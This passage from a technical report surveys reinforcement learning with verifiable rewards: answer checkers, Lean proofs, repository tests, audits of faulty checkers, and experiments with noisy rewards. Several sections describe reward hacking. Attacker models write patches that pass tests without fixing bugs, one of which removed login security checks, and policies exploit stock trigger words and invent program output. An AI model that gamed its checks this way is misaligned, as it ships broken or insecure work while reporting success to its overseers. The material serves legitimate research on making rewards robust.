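The accuracy part of the reward came from comparing a final answer with the answer key or running a program against prepared tests. The format part went to responses that kept the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. If each part is worth one point, a correct response in the right format earns 2 and a wrong one in the right format earns 1. Once every response in a group follows the format, the format point cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, and only correctness affects the training.

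The team chose not to use neural reward models to grade answers or individual steps in these tasks. They had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models to counter this would have required more computing and complicated the process.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent with a majority vote over 16 answers. Its responses grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, though neither was directly rewarded. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, presumably because some attempts had been reaching the old limit before giving an answer.

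R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for staying in one language, and a last round of reinforcement learning that combined the rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the reward models only for the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking. R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, though this isn't a controlled comparison because the two kinds of reward covered different tasks.

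### Matching a final answer

Lambert gives a simple example, which asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A verifier handles it in four steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box, a notation from mathematical typesetting.
2. A short search pattern extracts the contents of the box, here 77.
3. The verifier converts the answer and the key to a common form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal.
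4. If they match, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

This procedure does not check the reasoning. A model that leaves out 2 and 7 but counts 9 as a prime adds 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which also gives 77, and still gets the full reward.

The form of the answer also affects how reliable the signal is. If a model guesses at random in eight attempts at a question with four options, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one guess is right, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. With answers from 0 to 999, the chance is below 1 percent, which makes contest problems with numerical answers good training material. Proofs can't be checked by comparing final answers, because the whole argument is the answer.

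### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every inference. Training on it works like this:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean, and that statement stays fixed.
2. The policy writes a proof, mostly as short commands such as "use induction on n".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof with every inference spelled out.
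4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks each inference against the rules of the logic.
5. The verifier confirms that the policy hasn't changed the theorem, added assumptions, or left a gap with "sorry", the word Lean accepts in place of a missing step. If all is well, the reward is 1.

The lucky error with the primes would fail here, because Lean would reject the claim that 9 is prime. The remaining weak point is the translation into Lean. For example, (a − b) + b equals a in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 3. A careless translator can therefore turn a true statement into a false one, and then no attempt to prove it will earn a reward. A translation can also make a statement too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the policy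 can earn a reward without proving anything of interest.

### Running a repository's tests

Programmers usually keep a project's tests in the same repository (the folder holding its files and their history) as the code. When they fix a bug, they often add a test so that it doesn't return. Developers of language models can turn such a fix into a training task, using a design that the benchmark SWE-bench made standard in 2023:

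1. Restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
2. Run the tests on the old code and on the repaired code. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it must start passing. Tests that pass both times must keep passing.
3. Give the policy the bug report and the old code, without the new tests. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code until it decides that it has finished.
4. Run both groups of tests on the result. The reward is 1 only if every test passes.

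The tests that must start passing check whether the policy has removed the bug, and those that must keep passing check whether it did so by breaking something else.

### One bug, from report to reward

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has its own coding model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a real bug that the team uses to evaluate the model. Some of the company's software made a scoring request and tried again if it failed, up to three times. The user briefly reported that the second and third attempts had succeeded, but the program still ended with an error about three failed attempts. The model also got production logs, which contained unrelated warnings.

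The cause was a bug in esbuild, a tool the project used to translate newer JavaScript into an older form, and not in the code the user pointed to. Version 0.20.2 mistranslated a statement that closes a resource automatically. The translated code stored the first attempt's error in a variable and never cleared it, so it threw the old error again each time a later attempt succeeded.

To make this a training task, a developer could write two tests. One must fail before the fix and pass after it. In this test, the first request fails, the second succeeds, and the program has to return the second result. The other test must pass both before and after the fix. It makes all three requests fail and checks for an error. Both tests have to run on the translated code, because the bug wouldn't appear if the original source ran in a system that supports the newer statement, and the first test would pass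 without a fix.

Imagine that the policy produces four patches:

| Patch | Must start passing | Must keep passing | Reward | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to a version of esbuild without the fault | Pass | Pass | 1 | Repairs the same fault everywhere in the project |
| Puts each attempt in its own function, with fresh variables | Pass | Pass | 1 | Repairs this loop only |
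| Ignores any error that appears after a result has arrived | Pass | Pass | 1 | Hides the fault, and may hide real errors later |
| Returns the latest output and never reports failure | Pass | Fail | 0 | Breaks the error reporting |

GRPO gives the first three patches an advantage of +0.58 each and the last −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the patch that hides the fault as much as the one that repairs it everywhere. A test for errors during clean-up might separate them, but only if someone thought to write it. Other differences, such as whether the next programmer will understand the change, are hard to test.

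The Cursor team therefore reward coding style and communication as well as correctness, and penalize faults such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. They also watch for new behaviors during training. They adjusted the rewards when the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and when it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

Small extra rewards can have large effects under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If eight patches all pass but four lose 0.02 for style, the rewards are 1 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if four patches had passed and four had failed. For this reason, the Cursor team leaves out the division, so the advantages stay at +0.01 and −0.01.

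They also charge for effort, with a penalty that rises quickly at first and then flattens:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, for example, the penalty is x / (1 + x). The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty, while going from nine units to ten adds less than 0.01. The model learns to finish small requests quickly without stopping too early on large ones.

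### Why code suits reinforcement learning

Running a program takes few resources compared with other ways of checking whether work is good. If each of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training had needed ten seconds of testing, a thousand machines could have tested them all in about 15 hours. Having a person spend five minutes on each attempt would have taken more than 200 years of full-time work.

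The tests often exist already, because programmers wrote them to protect their own projects. A lawyer's files contain plenty of finished contracts, but no automatic test of whether a new one would hold up in court.

Code also allows training in an environment unusually close to the one where the policy will be used. A developer can copy a project into a container, an isolated software environment, and let the policy make mistakes there. The container runs the real program, so a fix that works in it will usually work outside. The Cursor team even trains with the same tools that its customers' agent uses. By contrast, a simulated patient or customer is only an approximation of a real one, and the policy can learn the simulation's quirks.

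Containers can also start from the same state thousands of times in parallel. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that this matters because reinforcement learning on hard problems has always needed many tries, and harder real-world tasks allow fewer. A company can't launch the same product 16 times and compare the results, and an experiment may take days to produce a result.

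People also pay for code. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026. With this much demand, developers can justify building thousands of training environments or buying them from specialist suppliers.

Some programming tasks take longer to check than others. In January 2025, Guo and colleagues wrote that testing whole software projects took so long that they had done little reinforcement learning on them, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at such work than its predecessor. Engineering can speed up testing, but they saw writing as a harder problem because they knew of no dependable reward for it.

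### How far checkable domains have come

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that the Lean version was at first 17.4 million lines long, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Nobody could check 17.4 million lines by eye, but Lean's kernel checks the proof, so people need to check only that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly. The kernel also makes it safe to shorten the proof, because the check fails if a cut removes a necessary step.

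The best-known measure for software is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

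METR also tested models on work that is hard to score, and found that they were improving there too, but from a lower level. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's staff then graded, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each result needs an expert's opinion, which makes it difficult both to measure progress on these tasks and to train models on them.

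### Whether the skills carry over

Developers hope that a model trained on mathematics and code will also get better at work nobody can check automatically. Careful reasoning, noticing mistakes and keeping to a long plan are useful in most jobs. But practice at passing tests may not improve a model's judgment about which research questions are worth asking or when a paragraph is dull.

Training may also add less new ability to carry over than the scores suggest. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model repeat solutions it could already find. As evidence against this, the Cursor team report that both the average score and the best-of-K score, which counts a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds, rose during their training. But best-of-K can rise without any new ability. If a model used to solve a task once in 100 tries and now solves it once in five, its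 best-of-8 score on that task rises from 8 to 83 percent, even though it could already find the solution. Settling the question would require comparing scores before and after training at a very large K.

The stages of DeepSeek-R1 come fairly close to an experiment on transfer. Guo and colleagues tested the model before and after a round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, and again before and after the final round, which added reward models trained on preferences and safety labels. The scores are percentages:

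| Benchmark | Reasoning round | Final mixed round |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 74.1 → 83.8 | 83.1 → 84.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judges the answers) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (a model judges the answers) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

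The reasoning round also helped with exam questions in subjects such as law and psychology, but those questions have definite answers too. On the two benchmarks that measure how much a judge likes an answer, one score rose a little and the other fell. Both scores jumped only in the final round, when training rewarded preference directly. The jump on ArenaHard probably overstates the improvement, since the helpfulness reward model had learned from comparisons made with ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the gain in mathematics was a recovery, because R1-Zero had already scored 77.9 percent and the examples of readable reasoning had lowered the score. Even so, the table suggests that skill transfers more easily to other questions with right answers than to what people or judges prefer.

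Later evidence is broader but harder to interpret. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to verify. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which also involves writing code but uses unusual machine-learning problems and gives the model no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at working without such tools, though it had too little early data to be sure. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, but cautioned that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

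Records of real work partly support both sides. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that benchmarks select clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what models can do in messy settings. From June to October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret that gap.

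Checkability doesn't explain all of the differences. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running its models, even though checkability is supposed to favour code. Difficulty and how much an agent needs to know about a particular system evidently matter as well.

Writing is the clearest example of a skill that has lagged. In the same November issue where he reported the shortened Riemann proof, Zvi called AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's opinion, but it is hard to imagine anyone saying the same about those models' mathematics.

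These records cannot isolate the effect of checkable tasks, because developers also train the same models on human preferences and other signals. A clean test would train only one of two copies of a model on mathematics and code, then have experts grade both on work without an answer key. Interconnects gives a plausible account of what such a test might find in its comments on OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports from web sources. It suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at the separate steps, such as searching and using tools, while prompts and longer running times put the steps together. The quality of the finished report remained a matter of human preference.

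## Errors in tests and answer checkers, 2025 to 2026

When people began to test the checkers used for verifiable rewards, they found that checkers accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones, and that some of these errors were common. After DeepSeek-R1, many researchers had treated these rewards as exact. Gupta and Joshi cite a claim in one paper that exact matching of answers is unhackable, and an argument in an earlier survey that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

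### Correct answers that a checker refuses

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in another form. Any rejection of such a rewrite is therefore a false negative, and nobody needs to judge the case. Xin ran four common checkers on these rewrites, leaving out the kinds outside a checker's stated scope.

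| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text cleaner from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation, then decimals |
| Three-stage checker (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | Crashes; every verdict it did return was right |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1% of failures) |

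The last two rows show the same open-source library with different settings, which gave different verdicts on 49.9 percent of the answers. A model's reported score therefore depends on a setting that papers rarely state. Most of the failures should be easy to fix because they involve formatting rather than algebra, such as when a checker accepts an expression but rejects it with a full stop at the end.

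Xin also tried wrong answers that were off by one. The three-stage checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01 percent, so it rejected all of these wrong answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. This fault doesn't affect AIME problems, whose answers stop at 999, but it would affect a training set with many large whole numbers.

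Models don't add stray full stops at the rate Xin did, so these figures are not error rates in training. Gupta and Joshi report that, on real model outputs for MATH-500, a standard set of 500 contest problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. On general science questions, such checkers accepted only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. Another audit found that 38.5 percent of 226,000 responses rejected by a checker were correct. Some papers quote this last figure as a false negative rate, but it is the share of rejected answers that were correct, which depends on how good the model is. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and the checker rejects 15 percent of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, 12 of every 32 rejections are mistakes, or 37.5 percent.

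### Tests that accept wrong code

Test suites have the opposite weakness, because they check only the cases that somebody thought of. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had screened for OpenAI. A language model read the bug report, the tests and the first lines of the real fix, and wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan tested each patch, then compared how the passing patches and the real fix behaved on extra inputs.

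With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 percent) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8 percent over three runs. It fell to 32.0 percent when the attacker could not see any of the real fix, which is closer to the situation of a policy in training. Many bugs have several reasonable fixes, so a patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. If only differences on inputs that the bug report describes count, the three rates fall to 8.2, 21.8 and 10.2 percent. The rate is still higher with the stronger attacker, so a test suite that was good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

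An earlier version of the paper gave the first rate as 28.6 percent, and Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats nearly the same number. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted as weak had accepted only the real fix, which the attacker had copied.

An attack shows what the tests allow, but a policy trying to solve the task may never write such a patch. Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers had already used to fine-tune an open coding agent. Of 873 such patches that differed in text from the real fix, 19.4 percent gave a different answer from it on a case the bug report described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes. One of these removed two security checks from a login service. The share judged to be wrong was 5.4 percent in a second training set and 2.3 percent in a third. All the reviewers were models,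 and a second reviewer's verdicts would have put the 6.9 percent figure anywhere from 6.4 to 10.5 percent. Rajan also audited Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that grades scientific results. Its graders were harder to cheat, and an agent told to do so failed on all 61 tasks it finished.

### Tests that refuse correct code

The same benchmark also has many tests that are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required specific details of the original programmer's solution. One test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another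 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI picked hard problems, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems are flawed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks marked 27.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 34.1 percent.

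In training, a task whose tests reject every correct fix gives all rollouts a reward of 0, so it provides no learning signal under GRPO. A policy that has memorized the original project can score higher by using the function name the tests require, so training on such tasks would reward memorization over the ability to repair code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning referred to the project's release notes.

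### Wrong answer keys and wrong theorems

Even a perfect checker will misgrade answers if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had two people correct a sample of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries. They found errors in 372 (62 percent). Gupta and Joshi list lower but still substantial error rates for other datasets, including 11 percent for the reference solutions in HumanEval.

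Zhu and Kang examined a mathematics dataset in which other researchers had replaced the correct answers with a model's wrong ones. At least 16.4 percent of the "wrong" answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers and the original key gave only one, or because the checker had not recognised an equivalent form of the original answer. Some of the experiments below used this dataset.

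In formal mathematics, a theorem that doesn't match the intended problem is like a wrong answer key. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software proved a fault, such as a false theorem or assumptions that contradicted each other. Many variants contain the same problems, so these numbers are not error rates.

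Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions, under which 2/0 and the square root of −1 both equal 0. Others are omissions. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version doesn't ask for those cases. Another is true only for finite-dimensional spaces, and the Lean version doesn't say so. The Lean version of one of Paul Erdős's open problems was weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it.

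These faults can move scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 theorems that were unprovable as stated. One prover then solved three of them and another solved two, both up from none. Scores fell when they tested provers on a corrected version of another benchmark, whose original theorems had been too weak.

In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug outside the kernel let one command report success without a complete proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

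### How much signal survives: Youden's J

To compare such errors, let f be the false positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that earn a reward, and m the false negative rate, the share of correct attempts that miss one. A correct attempt then earns 1 − m on average, and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

J = (1 − m) − f = 1 − f − m

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that is more likely to reward a wrong attempt than a correct one.

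Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the expected reward as f + J × (true reward). If a share c of the attempts is correct, the average reward is f + Jc. Subtracting it, as GRPO does, gives these average advantages before the division by the standard deviation:

- Correct attempts: (1 − m) − (f + Jc) = J(1 − c)
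- Wrong attempts: f − (f + Jc) = −Jc

With a perfect checker, they would be 1 − c and −c. Random errors therefore shrink the signal by the factor J but don't change its direction, as long as J is positive.

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and gets 5 percent right, and the checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of correct ones. The checker's J is 0.7, which seems fairly good.

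| | Attempts | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong | 950 | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 rewarded attempts are correct, or about 30 percent, yet the policy still improves. Each attempt gets a push equal to its reward minus the average reward of 0.135, which is +0.865 for rewarded attempts and −0.135 for unrewarded ones. The correct attempts receive 40 × 0.865 − 10 × 0.135 = +33.25 in total. The wrong ones receive 95 × 0.865 − 855 × 0.135 = −33.25, because the 855 small pushes down outweigh the 95 large pushes up.

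Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards weakens the signal further. With this checker, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts is 0.7/0.342, or about 2.05. With a perfect checker it would be 1/0.218, or about 4.59, so the checker's errors remove more than half of the signal. Rewards become more reliable as the policy improves. With the same error rates, once half of the policy's attempts are correct, 400 of every 450 rewarded attempts are correct.

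Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for b, the share of attempts that are wrong:

db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether wrong attempts become rarer or become dominant. The size of J affects only the speed, provided training runs long enough. Under this equation, a policy that makes no correct attempts (b = 1) never starts making them, however good the checker is.

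The researchers tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. In a training run of fixed length, slower learning also means a lower final score. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards, so J alone doesn't determine the final score, even when errors are random.

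### Experiments with random errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and reversed some of the test results. The trained model was then graded on 90 other problems with the correct results. It scored 0.890 when no results were reversed in training. When each problem's group of attempts had up to a 20 percent chance of having all its results reversed, the score stayed within one percentage point of that. It fell by 1.4 points at 25 percent and by 2.0 at 30 percent, and dropped sharply at 40 percent and above. The uncertainty is larger than the smaller of these differences. At 20 percent, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

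Reversing every pass or fail result in a group is a mild error. It turns each advantage into its negative, so if it happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. When p is 20 percent, 60 percent of the signal remains. If all the attempts in a group passed, reversing them makes them all fail, and the advantages are zero either way.

Errors in single attempts do more harm than errors in whole groups of attempts at the same rate. If all eight attempts at a problem pass and the checker wrongly fails one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is as good as the rest. The model's best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with 10 percent of rewards reversed in whole groups, and 0.864 with 10 percent reversed one attempt at a time. With single test results reversed, it was 0.854. The results for single-attempt errors come from only two runs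 each.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted the results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Neither judge had noise added to it, and the two may differ in the kind of mistakes they make as well as the number.

Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues obtained similar results in mathematics by reversing the rewards for a share of the questions. With 40 percent reversed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, against 75.85 percent with clean rewards. At 50 percent, where J is 0, it learned nothing. But a Llama model from Meta collapsed at 30 percent, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

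### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang removed the accidentally correct answers from the mathematics dataset described above, which left 12,769 problems, each labelled with a wrong answer that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. They then trained the same model on these problems. It scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on problems from another contest, AMC. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and 9.8 when all of them were.

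The wrong labels are answers that the model already tends to give, so it can earn rewards by repeating its mistakes. A random wrong number would almost never match one of its attempts. The model's average reward was much higher on these labels than on clean ones. Its responses grew shorter, and when given several tries per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

With one try per problem, the model trained on wrong labels still did better than before training, even though no correct answer ever earned a reward. This is probably because it learned the answer format. Zhu and Kang trained another copy that earned a reward for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, and it did about as well. They found that natural errors also lowered accuracy. Models trained on the original 600 BIRD tasks were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions.

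### Errors the policy can trigger

The most damaging errors are false positives that the policy can learn to produce. If the 95 false positives among the 1,000 attempts all contain the same stock phrase, because the checker accepts anything that includes it, the error rates are still 10 and 20 percent, and J is still 0.7. But every attempt with the phrase gets a push of +0.865, while the correct attempts average 33.25/50, or about +0.67. Training therefore increases the phrase's frequency faster than that of correct answers. As the phrase spreads, the false positive rate rises. When the phrase appears in 90 percent of wrong attempts, J is 1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1, and training has begun to push the policy away from correct answers.

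Random errors can't do this, because the 95 lucky attempts would have nothing in common for the policy to learn.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check these sums exactly, the researchers could add one fault at a time to a perfect checker and still measure true accuracy. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved on a single try.

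| Reward during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect checker | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
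| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Qwen lost 3.4 points when the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers. It lost nearly all of its score when the checker instead accepted answers containing one particular word, even though the model rarely used that word at first.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models answered differently after each one. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, so accuracy rose until nearly every attempt contained the word. From then on, every attempt earned the same reward and learning stopped. The word "python" led the models to write a program they couldn't run and invent its output. The reward reinforced the invented numbers along with the word.

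Egashira and colleagues predict how a fault will affect training from the "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given to the attempts containing the trigger. If it is negative, training collapses when the trigger is common at the start, but a rare trigger tends to die out before the policy can exploit it. If it is positive, the trigger spreads along with correct work, and accuracy levels off below what it could have reached.

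A checker with a lower initial error rate can lead to worse training. When the researchers made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it gave fewer false positives at the start, but training went worse, probably because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low. The effect of a fault also depends on how reliably its trigger works. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with the perfect checker.

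False negatives were less harmful than false positives because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning arithmetic, while OLMo learned to produce text whose language the detector misidentified.

Weak tests on real tasks can also be harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi compare training on the original tests of a Python benchmark with training on stronger ones. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The errors varied by task, so the policy found no single trick that worked across tasks. Rajan's two attackers give some reason to think a stronger policy might have found one.

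### Why the papers mostly agree

Plesner and colleagues studied different errors from Zhu and Kang, so their results need not conflict, even though one title suggests that noise is harmless and the other that it is destructive. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels stayed the same and matched the model's habits, and the "python" fault rewarded a single habit on every problem. Rad and colleagues' prediction that noise changes only the speed of learning applies to random errors and to long training.

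Limits on the training also explain some of the differences. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but lacked the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Restoring that limit recovered about six points in a short test. The collapse of Lv and colleagues' Llama model is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that tolerance of noise depends on the model as well as on the error.

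### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. These rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so the policy should learn nothing from them, but its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the AIME 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's release. Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations.

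Shao and colleagues themselves attribute the result to the limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. The usual 20 percent limit restricts increases for rare tokens, but a token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, so it never reaches the upper limit. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most. This Qwen model often reasons in the style of code, which seems to help it with mathematics, so strengthening that habit would raise its score.

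Another group blames contamination, arguing that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.60 percent of them, compared with 3.80 percent for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

A third group calculated that the effect of the update limit is too small to explain the gain. They also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and argue that the gain depends on how strong the model is to begin with.

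Contamination has the best direct evidence, and it explains the weak results on newer problems. It doesn't explain how a random reward would bring out remembered solutions, so it probably needs something like the first explanation as well. The gains in models outside the Qwen family are evidence against any explanation that depends on Qwen alone. The three groups used different prompts, models and limits, so their results don't yet establish which explanation is right. A fair test would train the same models with and without the update limit and grade them on problems written after the models were released.

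Zhu and Kang's correction of the dataset bears on a related claim by Shao and colleagues, that training on wrong labels works almost as well as training on correct ones. It doesn't affect the result for random rewards, because those rewards used no labels.

A rise on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a reward is good if the model is Qwen2.5-Math. Comparing the result with a run trained on random rewards would help, but few studies include such a run. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were in mathematics.

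### Repairs and their gains

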